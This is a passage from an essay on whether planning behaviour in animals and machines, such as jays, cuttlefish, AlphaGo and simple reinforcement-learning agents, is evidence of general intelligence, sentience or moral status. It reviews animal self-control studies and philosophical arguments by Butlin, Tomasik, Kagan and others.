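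In flexible planning, a system combines what it knows into a new sequence of actions when its goal or situation changes. This is rarer in simple systems, though how rare depends on how large a change the test demands. AlphaGo and many narrower programs can handle new positions in a familiar game, so f is high if that is enough to pass. If the test demands new kinds of task, f is much lower and a pass is stronger evidence. But coping with new kinds of task is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, so this test would partly measure intelligence.

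The value of f also depends on which systems researchers are comparing. An animal that can search through possible futures also has to perceive, remember and find food, whereas a programmer can build a program that only searches. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik 2014) describes a similar problem with the mirror test of self-awareness, which an animal passes by using its reflection to find a mark on its face. A programmer could train a robot to detect and touch such a mark, which would make the test meaningless. Tomasik recommends using many varied tests. Passing three tests like the easier one above would raise the probability of intelligence from 20% to 46%, but only if the tests were independent. If a system used the same trick to pass all three, the second and third results would add no evidence.

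### Self-control and other abilities

Experiments on self-control, which a planner needs to give up something now for something better later, provide some evidence that such abilities go together in animals. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022) gave ten Eurasian jays five tasks. One tested memory for places, one tested whether the birds understood that hidden objects still exist, and three tested learning. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical component, which Schnell and colleagues interpret as general intelligence, accounted for 93.4% of the variation in scores.

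They then tested how long each jay would wait for a mealworm, its favourite food. The bird could eat a piece of bread or cheese from an open drawer, or leave it and wait between 5 and 320 seconds for a second drawer to open and give access to the worm. When the worm was visible but the birds could never get it, they always ate the bread or cheese, so dislike of that food does not explain why they left it when they could get the worm.

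When the alternative was their second-favourite food, the jays' longest waits averaged 72 seconds. According to the University of Cambridge, two birds, Dolci and Homer, waited no more than 20 seconds, while JayLo ignored a piece of cheese for over five minutes. The ranking by waiting time almost matched the ranking on the five tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.956. If there were no ties, 44 of the 45 pairs of birds came in the same order on both measures. When the alternative was their third-favourite food, tau was 0.722. That figure excludes JayLo, who had stopped eating the alternative even when she could not get the worm.

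Schnell and colleagues acknowledge that the more intelligent jays may simply have learned the rules of the waiting task faster. They reply that four of the five tasks did not directly test the ability to hold back. This makes it less likely that this ability explains the whole correlation, but does not rule out faster learning, which three of the tasks measured. Some birds may also have been calmer or more motivated during testing, which could have improved all their scores. A study of ten birds from one social group cannot separate these explanations.

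An animal can also wait without planning. The jays could see the worm throughout, and they often waited until about their personal limit before giving up. Schnell and colleagues suggest that the birds may not have been able to anticipate the length of the delay, because a bird that knew it could not wait long enough might have eaten the bread sooner. As with the gate learner, longer waits may reflect only a γ closer to 1.

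In *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, Beran and Hopkins (2018) measured how often 40 chimpanzees chose to wait for a delayed reward and how well they waited once they had chosen to. The chimpanzees also did a set of other tasks, none of which directly measured self-control. General intelligence was most closely related to how well they waited, not to how often they chose to wait. This is a difficulty for Dung, because choosing the delayed reward seems closer to planning than sitting through the delay does. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* describes a study in which 18 capuchin monkeys often chose the delayed reward and then failed to wait for it.

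Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) found in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* that cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds for better food, and that those that waited longer did better on a learning task. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* reports that only six animals took part, after two others refused. The researchers suggest that self-control in cuttlefish is a by-product of staying camouflaged on the sea bed for long periods. If so, patience can evolve for reasons unrelated to planning. Schnell told Live Science that researchers would need to test other abilities, such as spatial memory, to link the cuttlefish's self-control to intelligence.

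These three studies compared individuals of the same species. Dung's conjecture also covers differences between species and between animals and machines, where a correlation found within one species might not hold. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a study that tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of grabbing straight at it. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, but it is not a measure of intelligence. The review also expresses doubt that the results show much about how self-control evolved.

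Comparisons of learning are also mixed. In some studies that Veit and colleagues review, chickens did as well as crows when the rewarded option changed, but in another, members of the crow family did clearly better than chickens and quails.

### Specialists that plan well

A specialist can plan well without being generally intelligent. AlphaGo is one example, and the memory tests on chickadees suggest that food-storing birds may be specialists too.

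Dung bases his conjecture on the notion of general intelligence in a 2020 paper by the philosopher Henry Shevlin on whether that notion could guide research on artificial consciousness. He also claims that even minimal planning depends on a non-trivial degree of intelligence, citing *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022) by the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo. The gate learner is a counterexample to this claim. The conjecture about long-term planning is more plausible, at least for animals. An animal uses the same brain for all its tasks, so better memory or faster learning could improve many abilities at once.

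Among machines, any correlation between planning and general intelligence would depend largely on what developers chose to build. If they built mostly game-playing programs, many excellent planners would have little general intelligence, but the two would occur together more often if they built mostly language-model agents trained on many kinds of work. Testing a new machine on a wide range of tasks would therefore be a better way to judge its general intelligence than inferring it from the machine's planning.

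### From planning to sentience

According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, an argument from planning to moral status needs the further premise that systems that plan in this way are more likely to be sentient. General intelligence could connect planning to sentience if it is itself a marker of sentience.

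Each extra step weakens the inference. Suppose that half of all generally intelligent systems are sentient and a tenth of the others are, and that planning is evidence of sentience only because it is evidence of intelligence. If 20% of systems are intelligent, a system has an 18% chance of being sentient before any test. Passing the easier planning test raises this to 21%, and passing the harder one raises it to 43%. These figures are also invented, and they assume the disputed premise that sentience is more common among intelligent systems. If it were equally common in both groups, neither test would change the probability of sentience.

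*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* argues for a more direct link between planning and consciousness. It proposes that the biological function of consciousness is to give an animal a survey of its body and surroundings that supports complex, planned decisions. Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning are therefore the first of its six indicators. Others include episodic memory, susceptibility to illusions, and brain structures that combine information from several senses. No single indicator is decisive, and the review recommends looking for consistency among them.

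On this account, a rat that passes a devaluation test provides some evidence of consciousness, but the gate learner's stored values do not provide this kind of evidence. Planning is weaker evidence in machines because, even if animals need a conscious survey to plan well, R-Max searches forwards using two tables that its programmer could print out. The 2019 review did not class the machines of its time as conscious, and predicted that any evidence would build up gradually as people studied machines in many situations.

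Veit and colleagues instead assume that crows and their relatives are conscious, and profile their experience along five dimensions: the senses, evaluation, the self, unity at one moment and unity over time. Evidence of planning seems most relevant to unity over time. Because the profile assumes consciousness, this evidence can help describe the birds' experience but does not support the assumption that they are conscious.

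An experiment described in the same review provides more direct evidence of consciousness. Researchers trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a very faint stimulus. The crows' neurons responded in two stages, and the researchers linked the first to unconscious detection and the second to conscious perception. This evidence does not depend on whether crows plan.

If moral status depends on sentience, evaluation is the most relevant of the five dimensions, because it covers pleasure, pain and other good and bad feelings. A jay's feelings could matter morally even if it never thought about the future. Veit and colleagues consider the ability to trade off competing motives perhaps the strongest evidence of rich evaluation, but they found very little research on it in corvids. However, ravens made more pessimistic judgements after watching a companion in a bad mood, which suggests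 that their own mood had changed.

### States that evaluate

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposes what a conscious state must do to be valenced, meaning that it feels good or bad. It must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or a stimulus, and motivate a response that treats this thing as good or bad. For example, pain from touching a bruise makes a person stop touching it. A state that simply triggers a conditioned left turn at a junction does not qualify, because turning left does not treat the junction as good or bad. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should influence further thinking instead of causing an action directly.

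Rats in the devaluation experiments may have had states of this kind. A rat that drank sugar water again after being ill responded to the taste in a way that later made it work less for the sugar. If the rat consciously disliked the taste, that dislike was a valenced experience. The experiment shows that the rat's behaviour changed, but not whether the rat felt anything.

Butlin reaches different conclusions about valenced experience in different RL systems. In ordinary model-free training, the reward comes only after a simple network has processed an input and produced an output. It determines how the network's connections change, but it cannot affect how the network processed that input. Assuming that a valenced experience evaluating the input would have to occur during processing, the network does not have one. The conclusion could be different for a network that received its past rewards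 as part of a later input and used them to choose. Llama did something like this in the experiment by Demircan and colleagues, because its prompt included the rewards from earlier rounds.

DQN's stored values do not fit the proposal well either. They are the final result of its evaluation of the available moves, so Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation. AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate because it evaluates positions that AlphaGo might reach, and these evaluations affect which move AlphaGo chooses. The network does this after training has ended, so Butlin sees no reason to think that a system must be receiving rewards to have valenced states.

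On this analysis, forward search matters because it requires an agent to evaluate situations it has only imagined. But Butlin's conditions are easy to meet. R-Max might meet them, because it evaluates food it has not yet reached. Most people would not conclude that R-Max enjoys the prospect of food. The conditions identify which states would feel good or bad if the system were conscious, so drawing conclusions about AlphaGo's welfare from its evaluations still requires a premise about consciousness.

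### Tomasik's case for simple learners

Tomasik argues that even today's simple RL agents deserve slight moral consideration, which in 2014 meant programs much simpler than current language-model agents. His argument has three premises:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many mental operations relevant to well-being a mind carries out and how complex they are.
2. Artificial RL algorithms carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
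3. These operations are relevant to an agent's well-being.

He concludes that RL agents deserve "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical consideration". For the second premise, he cites evidence that the brain's dopamine system carries out a form of temporal-difference learning, which the gate learner also uses.

The first premise is a claim about consciousness. Tomasik defends it on the grounds that brains vary gradually across species and parents differ little from their offspring, so sentience is unlikely to have appeared in a single generation. Someone who thinks sentience is either present or absent would reject the premise. Tomasik replies that this person should still give some probability to RL programs having experiences that matter morally. But that probability could be too small to make a practical difference, and the argument provides no way to estimate it.

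Butlin's analysis gives a reason to doubt the third premise, because a reward signal can change a network's connections without the network evaluating anything as good or bad. Tomasik's argument also does not depend on planning. The bandit learner learns from reward too, so it would presumably deserve some moral consideration even though its actions never prepare for later ones.

The size of the effect also depends on the number of agents. If an RL agent mattered a millionth as much as a jay, a million of them would together matter as much as one jay. Tomasik does not consider RL programs a top ethical priority, but thinks they could become more important as people use them more widely.

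### Moral status from agency alone

Some philosophers think agency can give a being moral status without consciousness. *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (Ladak, 2023) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Shelly Kagan in which scientists discover a civilization of robots that have complex goals and make plans but are not conscious. A scientist captures one to dissect it, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks dissecting the robot would be horrendous because of its agency.

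This argument assumes that the robots' agency is enough for moral status, even if they are not conscious. Ladak points out that the story is so emotive that it is hard to tell whether agency explains our reaction. A reader who pictures a pleading mother may imagine she feels something, even though the story says she does not.

The philosopher Erica Neely argues that a person who cannot feel pain can still be wronged by someone who steps on her foot, because she does not want this to happen. The example shows that harm does not require pain. But the person is conscious, so the example does not show that frustrating the desires of a being without consciousness would be wrong.

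Kagan also thinks that even minimal agency is enough for moral standing, and he describes agency as having preferences, desires and plans and acting on them. If minimal planning in Dung's sense counted, the gate learner might qualify, and erasing its three numbers could be wrong for the learner's own sake. Ladak finds it unclear whether anything can matter to a being that has goals but no feelings, but he still sees a strong case for giving moral standing to some non-conscious AI systems if their preferences and goals are complex enough.

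Dung suggests that minimal goal-directedness would be necessary for moral status based on agency, but not sufficient, because a system can have it without its interests mattering to it. The ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them might be sufficient, since a being that does this cares about them. Nobody has shown that jays can do this, but the proposal does not make reflection necessary for moral status, so a jay could still have moral status through sentience.

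Planning may matter more to what we owe a being that already has moral status. Ladak describes a proposal that different rights require different capacities, with a right not to suffer pain requiring sentience and a right to freedom perhaps requiring goals and rational choice. Dung suggests that death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals. If jays are sentient, hurting one is wrong whether or not it plans. But if a jay hides nuts because it expects to be hungry in the morning, killing it painlessly overnight would also frustrate a goal it had for the next day.
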